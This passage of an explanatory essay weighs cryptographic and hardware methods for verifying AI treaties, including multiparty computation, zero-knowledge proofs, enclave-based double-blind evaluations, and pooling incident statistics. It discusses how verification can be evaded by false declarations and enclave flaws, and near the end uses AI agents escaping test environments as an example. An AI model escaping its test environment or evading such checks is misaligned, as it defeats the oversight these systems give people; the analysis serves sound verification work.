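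But a state that expects an embarrassing answer can disconnect its server, perhaps after seeing the answer, and leave the others without one. Baker and colleagues noted that an agreement could treat refusal to cooperate as a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. Such an agreement would still have to allow for genuine faults, since the Estonian student study needed about 25 restarts even among three friendly organisations. A fair rule might set a deadline and require each state to rerun the computation with the inputs it had already committed to, so that a state could delay the answer but not change its figures.

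Covert security, the middle setting that Lindell described, might also be enough. Aumann and Lindell (2009) argued that a good chance of catching a cheat is enough in many settings. States care about being caught, but this deters them only if others can prove the cheating and penalize it. Covert security also detects only cheating in the protocol's messages, so it would miss Elm's false 90.

A neutral country or international agency could run a third server. If the protocol needed two honest servers out of three, each state would have to trust the host not to collude with the other state. Danish farmers had to trust SIMAP in the same way, but SIMAP was an unlikely target for two foreign intelligence services. The states could avoid this by using a protocol that tolerates two dishonest servers. The neutral host would then mainly serve as a witness to who had disconnected. Baker and colleagues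 thought that developers would find a third-party verifier easier to trust, but that such a verifier would take longer to set up and would lack the major powers' intelligence.

They also described a physical way to divide control. The verifier would supply and secure a small group of computers, while the developer would control the building's outside connections and search people as they left. The verifier could then trust the calculation, and the developer could limit what anyone learned from it. This avoids the overhead of MPC, though both sides have to trust their guards.

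In some proposals, the power to halt is the system's purpose. A large training run would start only after several governments had signed a cryptographic approval. Ansari rated this idea speculative, with no prototype and no settled answer to what happens if one government fails to respond.

### Sealed declarations in arms control

Nuclear negotiators face a similar conflict between secrecy and verification. In talks over North Korea's weapons, the US wanted a complete list of nuclear sites at the start. North Korea had reason to refuse, because the US could use the list to choose bombing targets if the talks failed.

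*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) proposed a way to commit to the whole list and reveal it gradually. North Korea would divide its territory into 151,200 points, roughly a mile apart, and write an entry for each one, even where there was nothing to declare. It would hash each entry together with a random number, then repeatedly hash the results in pairs until a single number remained. It would publish only that number.

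To reveal one site, North Korea would show that site's entry and 18 of the intermediate hashes. Inspectors could then recalculate the published number and confirm that the entry had been there from the start, without learning anything about the other sites. They would visit the site, compare the weapons with the entry and tag them.

The empty entries help expose omissions. If the US saw suspicious activity at a place North Korea had not disclosed, it could ask North Korea to open the entry for that point. If the entry described a weapons site, inspectors could visit later as planned. If the entry was empty, North Korea would have to allow a special inspection. Philippe and colleagues argued that this risk would give North Korea a reason to declare everything at the start.

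*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) extends the idea to individual warheads. Each time a warhead moved or changed status, its owner would add a new commitment to that warhead's record, along with a zero-knowledge proof that the change followed the treaty. The system combines American and Russian hash functions, so neither country has to trust the other's standard. The developers showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023.

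Perry and Zhukov acknowledged that any such system depends on accurate data. They argued that both countries already keep careful inventories because losing track of a warhead would be dangerous, and that satellites or spies might expose a false inventory. AI developers also keep records for their own use, such as chip schedules and bills for cloud customers. But a company that trains a model on its own chips has no customer who would notice a missing entry.

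AI is also harder to inspect because a finished training run leaves the chips looking as they did before, whereas a warhead is still there when the inspector arrives. Past nuclear treaties mostly counted missiles and bombers, which are easier to see than warheads. The AI equivalent would be to count chips, but the count doesn't show what the chips computed, so someone has to record that while they are running.

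Both nuclear proposals also work without MPC, because each country is proving facts about its own data. Each of the five developers would be doing the same. The limit is public, so Elm could commit to its figure and give a zero-knowledge proof that the figure is below 100. MPC is useful when the answer depends on secrets from several parties, as with the total for all five developers or a check of Elm's chips against a supplier's sales.

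### The case for using MPC anyway

A system that can't stop a determined liar may still be useful. Alder, Beech, Cedar and Damson obeyed the limit but might have refused to publish their figures. With MPC, they could take part at little risk to their trade secrets, and the verifier could spend more of its time on companies that refused. Honest developers might also accept closer measurement if they knew nobody would see the raw readings.

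A false declaration can also be useful evidence later. Suppose an employee reveals Elm's secret data centre two years afterwards. If Elm had committed to its figure, it would have to open the commitment and show that it entered 90, or refuse and openly break the agreement. It could no longer say that it misunderstood the question or had always meant to include the other site. This requires a permanent link between each input and the company that supplied it. The Boston system would be a poor model because it deliberately avoided such links to protect employers.

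The threat of punishment could then make lying unprofitable. If exceeding the limit is worth $1 billion to Elm and the chance of exposure is one in ten, a penalty above $10 billion would be enough. A higher chance of exposure would allow a smaller penalty, so inspections and whistleblowers matter even if they miss most violations.

This argument is fairly persuasive for companies under a national regulator, which can demand documents, question employees and prosecute managers who sign false statements. Ansari likewise distinguished commercial cheats, who may comply if evasion costs too much, from states that can attack the hardware.

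The threat of punishment is much weaker between rival states. Baker and colleagues listed sanctions, export controls and even military attacks as possible responses to a violation, but all of these would also hurt the countries that used them. A state might risk punishment if it expected the forbidden model to give it a lasting military lead. Proof of the lie could arrive after the model had changed the balance of power, when the other side was less able to punish the state that lied.

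## Which AI verification tasks could be computed this way

If Elm had entered its true figure of 180 units, MPC would have given a correct answer. When the inputs are true, whether MPC is practical depends on how much work the computation takes. Adding up developers' declared figures is as easy as adding up Boston's payrolls. Running a large language model under MPC can take about ten thousand times as long as running it normally, which is the main reason outside testers of private models have used secure enclaves instead.

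### Declared figures, chips and training data

If 1,000 data centres declared their computing every week for a year, the servers would have 52,000 numbers to process. In 2008, the Danish auction processed about nine million in half an hour on three laptops. The servers would mostly add numbers, then compare each developer's total with the limit. Even if malicious security tripled the computation, the load would still be so small that rivals would have no reason to settle for weaker security.

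Matching lists of chips is also cheap. If a chip maker sold Elm 12,000 chips and only 11,400 of their serial numbers match those in Elm's declared data centres, the verifier can ask about the other 600. Google's advertising system matched two lists of 100,000 people in 74 seconds with 8 megabytes of traffic. At that rate, matching two lists of all roughly 20 million advanced AI chips would take about four hours, use 1.6 gigabytes of traffic and cost less than 20 cents. That protocol had only semi-honest security, but a version secure against cheating would be affordable even if it cost 100 times as much.

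Checking training data is a bigger job. Suppose a developer trained a model on ten billion documents, and a verifier has a secret list of forbidden ones, such as instructions for making a virus more dangerous. The developer could look up a fingerprint of each document in that list, much as DNA companies look up pieces of an order. SecureDNA's prototype could screen about ten billion letters of DNA a year for $8,000, so looking up one fingerprint per document might cost about as much.

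But changing a single character would change a document's fingerprint. Cutting each document into 1,000 overlapping passages would catch most partial copies and raise the cost to roughly $8 million, which is still small next to the cost of training a leading model. It would not catch paraphrases. SecureDNA adds predicted variants of each hazard to its list, but a paragraph has too many possible rewordings for that.

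### Testing a private model with private questions

An outside body may want to test a model with questions the developer has never seen, so that the developer can't train the model to pass. The developer won't hand over the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, because anyone who has them can copy the model. Both sides have a secret, so the task suits MPC in principle. They would split the weights and the questions among several servers, which would run the model without reconstructing either and reveal only the score.

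A language model mostly multiplies large tables of numbers, which MPC does fairly well. Between these multiplications, it applies functions such as softmax, which uses exponentials and division to turn scores into proportions. The servers must compute these functions through long chains of operations on hidden numbers or replace them with simpler approximations. The model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it, so extra machines can answer more questions at once but do little to speed up a single answer.

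*FuseFSS* (2026) reports measurements for BERT-large, a 2018 model with about 340 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. Under semi-honest security, two servers with one modern graphics processor each took 3.0 seconds and exchanged 2.4 gigabytes to process 128 tokens. They also needed 37 gigabytes of single-use keys, which took another 2.5 seconds to generate.

A developer might use a model of this size, which is too small to hold a conversation, to filter out dangerous requests. Suppose a safety institute has 1,000 secret test requests of 128 tokens each and wants to know how many the filter catches. The servers would need 50 minutes for the test and 41 minutes to generate the keys, and would exchange 2.4 terabytes. If a third party generated the keys and sent them over a one-gigabit connection, delivering all 37 terabytes would take more than three days. That delay could be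 acceptable for an annual test, since the Estonian statisticians waited 16 days for their data.

Testing a model that writes answers takes far longer. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), PUMA was the first system to run a model with seven billion weights under MPC. It used three servers with semi-honest security and took about five minutes per token. At that speed, a test of 1,000 questions with 100-token answers would take about 347 days, or three and a half days if split among 100 groups of three servers. Without MPC, an ordinary graphics processor can generate dozens of tokens a second with a model that size.

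Larger models often save computation by using only some of their weights for each token. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion weights but uses about 16 billion at a time. Which weights it uses depends on the question, so revealing them would leak information about the question. The servers could prevent this by computing with all the weights. If PUMA's running time grew in proportion to the number of weights, computing with all 400 billion would take nearly five hours per token. In many safety tests, the model also has to carry out a long task with software tools, which can take many thousands of tokens.

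Hiding less information greatly reduces how much data the servers must send. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) describes a small model that predicts how a drug will interact with a protein. With the drug, the protein and the model's weights all secret, each server sent 481 megabytes per prediction. A better method of comparing hidden numbers reduced this to 41.5 megabytes. Hiding only the drug, and designing the model around that, reduced it to half a megabyte.

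For a language model, the equivalent would be to publish the weights and hide only the questions. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind, in which the user's computer masks its data and an outside server does most of the multiplication at almost its normal speed. MPC adds the least computation in this setting, but verifiers also need it least here, because an evaluator that can download the weights can test the model on its own machines.

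### Re-running training

*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) puts the overhead of MPC and homomorphic encryption at two to four orders of magnitude. At that rate, repeating a three-month training run on the same number of chips would take 25 to 2,500 years. Repeating a random thousandth of it would take nine days to two and a half years, and each computing party would need its own large cluster.

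MPC would also make it harder to reproduce an honest result exactly, because AI chips round numbers during a computation, while MPC usually works with whole numbers. MPC is unnecessary here because all the secrets belong to the developer, who can prove facts about them alone.

### Proving where an answer came from

A zero-knowledge proof can replace MPC if the evaluator is willing to show the developer the questions. The developer first commits to the weights, so it can't adjust the model afterwards. It then receives the questions, runs the model on them and proves that the answers came from the committed weights. The evaluator has to write new questions for the next test because the developer has now seen these.

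These proofs have become much faster. *DiFR* (2025) cites an earlier system that took 2,646 seconds to prove a single token from a model with seven billion weights. Merbaum and colleagues reported that Anthropic's FlashProve (2026) took 58.8 seconds on one H100 chip to prove the next token from Llama 4 Maverick after a 1,024-token prompt, and that checking the proof took about 21 seconds. Proving 24 prompts together reduces the average to about nine seconds per prompt. At that rate, proving one-token answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions would take less than three hours.

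*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved a whole 4,096-token sequence from a model with 32 billion weights in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, 41 to 50 times as long as computing the tokens took. A thousand such proofs would take 26 hours and cost about $64. However, the proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculated that about 20,000 of them would reveal the weights. FlashProve hides the weights, but it doesn't check the random sampling often used to pick each token.

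Both systems prove the behaviour of a whole-number version of the model, which can behave differently from the one customers use. Sable's version chose the same next token as the original at only 86% of positions in a standard text. The differences may matter less for test scores, since whole-number versions of two other models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. Still, either the developer would have to give customers the whole-number version, or the verifier would have to accept a test of a similar model.

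*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) avoids this by proving random samples of the original computation. By default, the method can accept an answer even if just under half of the computation behind it was wrong. This limit is strict enough to catch a company that secretly answers with a cheaper model, but too loose for many safety rules. Lowering it to a tenth of the computation would make the proof take about 6.6 times as much computation to produce.

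Proofs about training are at an earlier stage. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that proving a 512-token challenge on a model with 13 billion weights took 131 seconds, plus about half an hour to commit to the weights. A training run on a trillion tokens contains about two billion 512-token stretches, so a verifier could check only a sample. The 3,200 random checks in Cankaya and colleagues' example would take about two months on the same hardware if each needed a new commitment.

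### Why verifiers prefer hardware

A secure enclave can process secrets from both sides at close to normal speed. After each side checks the enclave's report of which code it will run, the developer sends it the encrypted weights and the evaluator sends it the encrypted questions. Song cites measurements on an H100 in which this protection reduced throughput by 2.9% when the chip served 64 requests at once and by 15.4% when it served one.

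| Method | Time for a 1,000-question test | Hides the questions from the developer? | Who must be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPC | 347 days (7 billion weights, 100-token answers, one group of three servers) | Yes | Operators not to collude, and with PUMA to follow the protocol |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Under 3 hours (400 billion weights, one-token answers, one chip) | No | Nobody to run the model honestly, but the proof software must be sound |
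| Secure enclave | 3–15% longer than normal | Yes | Chip maker, and often the cloud company |

The three tests differ, but not enough to explain the large gap between MPC and the other methods. Proofs could also get faster. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a summary of a meeting on AI verification, reports that proofs able to keep up with leading models are increasingly plausible in the coming years.

Recent proposals favour hardware partly because of cost, but also because hardware could record what the chips did, whereas MPC relies on whatever data the developer enters. Baker and colleagues pointed out that some of the necessary security features are already common in AI chips because they protect against hackers.

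But enclaves have had serious flaws, often in the software around the chip. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an audit of an enclave system that lets WhatsApp run AI on private messages. The audit found 28 problems, eight of them severe. In one case, the system loaded some settings after recording the fingerprint of its code, so an insider could have changed its behaviour without changing the fingerprint that users check.

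The security firm CENSUS tested Google's cloud enclaves for AI and found that the basic protections worked, but users couldn't inspect the source code of some of the software that starts the machine, and they depended on services run by the vendor. The question the Danish designers raised about who would administer a hardware box is therefore still open.

In an audit of a company, it may be reasonable to trust the chip maker and the cloud provider, because neither would gain much from helping the company cheat. Trusting them is a much bigger problem between states, which may be able to tamper with the chips. If enclaves ran the tests, the developers could still use MPC to combine the scores, which would take negligible computation.

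### What the first pilots tested

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried an enclave evaluation in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, explains that the trial used harmless substitutes for the secrets. GPT-2, a public model from 2019, replaced Anthropic's model, and five rows of a public biology dataset replaced the institute's questions.

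A researcher wrote the test code using mock data. Both organisations then reviewed and approved the code, and the enclave ran it and sent the result to the researcher. The whole process took 28 minutes with everyone on one call, including 71 seconds to transfer the files and run the test. The pilot showed that two organisations could agree on a computation and run it, but not that either would trust the system with a real secret. The researcher could see the full design of the model.

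The pilot described in *Double Blind Evals* used real confidential material. In the summer of 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished questions from the industry group MLCommons. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the evaluators never saw the weights and Google never saw the questions or the answers.

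"Frontier-class" is a generous description of Flash-Lite, which Google had described as the fastest and cheapest model in its family and which had been generally available for a year. It fitted on one H100 chip, while the largest models need many working together. The pilot's organisers named encrypted clusters as their next goal.

The code review was also incomplete. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the plan was to let Google hide small proprietary parts of its code as long as those parts could call only approved operations, none of which could reach the network. AVERI could then approve code it could not read, because that code would have no way to send the questions out. But rewriting the model's software to fit this plan was too large a job, so AVERI knowingly went ahead with some of the code unchecked.

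AVERI also relied on Google for part of the security. The enclave ran in Google's cloud, and Google's services signed and checked the report proving which code was running. This should protect the questions from a curious employee on the Gemini team, but it protects them less well from Google as a whole, the party evaluators would most want to exclude if the stakes were high.

AVERI gave Google its results in confidence and nobody published a score, so outsiders can't judge whether secret questions led to different findings. The published overhead of under 5% came from Nvidia's own measurements of the chip. According to MINT Research, the organisers found that most of the work was in legal agreements, code review and coordination. MPC would not have removed any of that work.

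It is unclear how much secrecy had blocked such tests. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) wrote in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that contracts and promises not to log questions "have long kept external test prompts confidential". So evaluators had already been testing Google's models, and the enclave replaced a promise with partial technical protection. The improvement would matter most for questions that a government would never send to a company, such as classified ones about cyberattacks, but neither pilot included such questions.

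The research group EleutherAI used the same software to let outsiders examine a private training dataset without seeing the data. NIST has agreed to work with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both the developer's model and the data owner's test material. A new Illinois law may increase demand for enclaves, because it will require large AI developers to pay for independent audits from 2028. However, auditors could meet that requirement without enclaves by working inside a developer's offices.

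### Pooling incidents instead of policing rivals

MPC fits better where developers want to learn from one another, as companies have done in cybersecurity. Companies seldom reveal what attacks cost them, because the figures could embarrass them or help someone suing them. In 2020, researchers at MIT reported a trial of SCRAM, a system that let six large companies combine such figures in encrypted form without having to show their records to one another or to MIT.

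The trial produced two sets of results. One showed how widely the companies had adopted each of 171 security measures, so each company could see where it lagged behind. The other linked the losses from 49 incidents to the security failures behind them, which could help a company decide what to fix first. But 49 incidents are too few for reliable estimates once divided among many kinds of failure. Like the Boston study, the trial needed only simple calculations on figures participants had little reason to falsify.

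AI developers could pool incident data in the same way. Suppose five developers count how often an AI agent broke out of its test environment and how many hours their agents worked. Their combined total is 30 escapes in 15 million hours, or two per million. Damson, one of the five, had 10 escapes in 4 million hours, or 2.5 per million, so it learns that its rate is above average. It can also subtract its own figures from the totals to find that the other four had 20 escapes in 11 million hours, but it can't tell how many each of them had.

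The servers would have to add up only ten numbers. Agreeing on what counts as an escape would be harder, because a developer with better monitoring would otherwise look worse than one that misses most of its incidents. Having few participants or few incidents would also be a problem. An AI project that included only the developers of the most capable models might barely reach the Boston study's minimum of five participants. For rare incidents, the developers could publish one total for several years or merge similar categories.

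A rate also doesn't explain how an escape happened. Engineers would learn more from a detailed account of a single incident, but MPC can't anonymise that account if the details reveal the company. Pooled statistics would be most useful for showing which problems are common enough to justify writing one.

Developers would have less reason to lie than under a treaty, as long as nobody used the figures to punish them. If a regulator could fine Damson for its 10 escapes, Damson would have the same incentive as Elm to enter a false number. A project meant for learning would therefore work better if it were separate from enforcement and revealed only totals.

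Developers could also use PSI to find customers whom several of them had banned, for example for seeking help with a biological weapon. The matching would take about as little computation as comparing advertising lists. But each match would cast suspicion on a particular person, so the developers would need legal permission to share it, as banks do.
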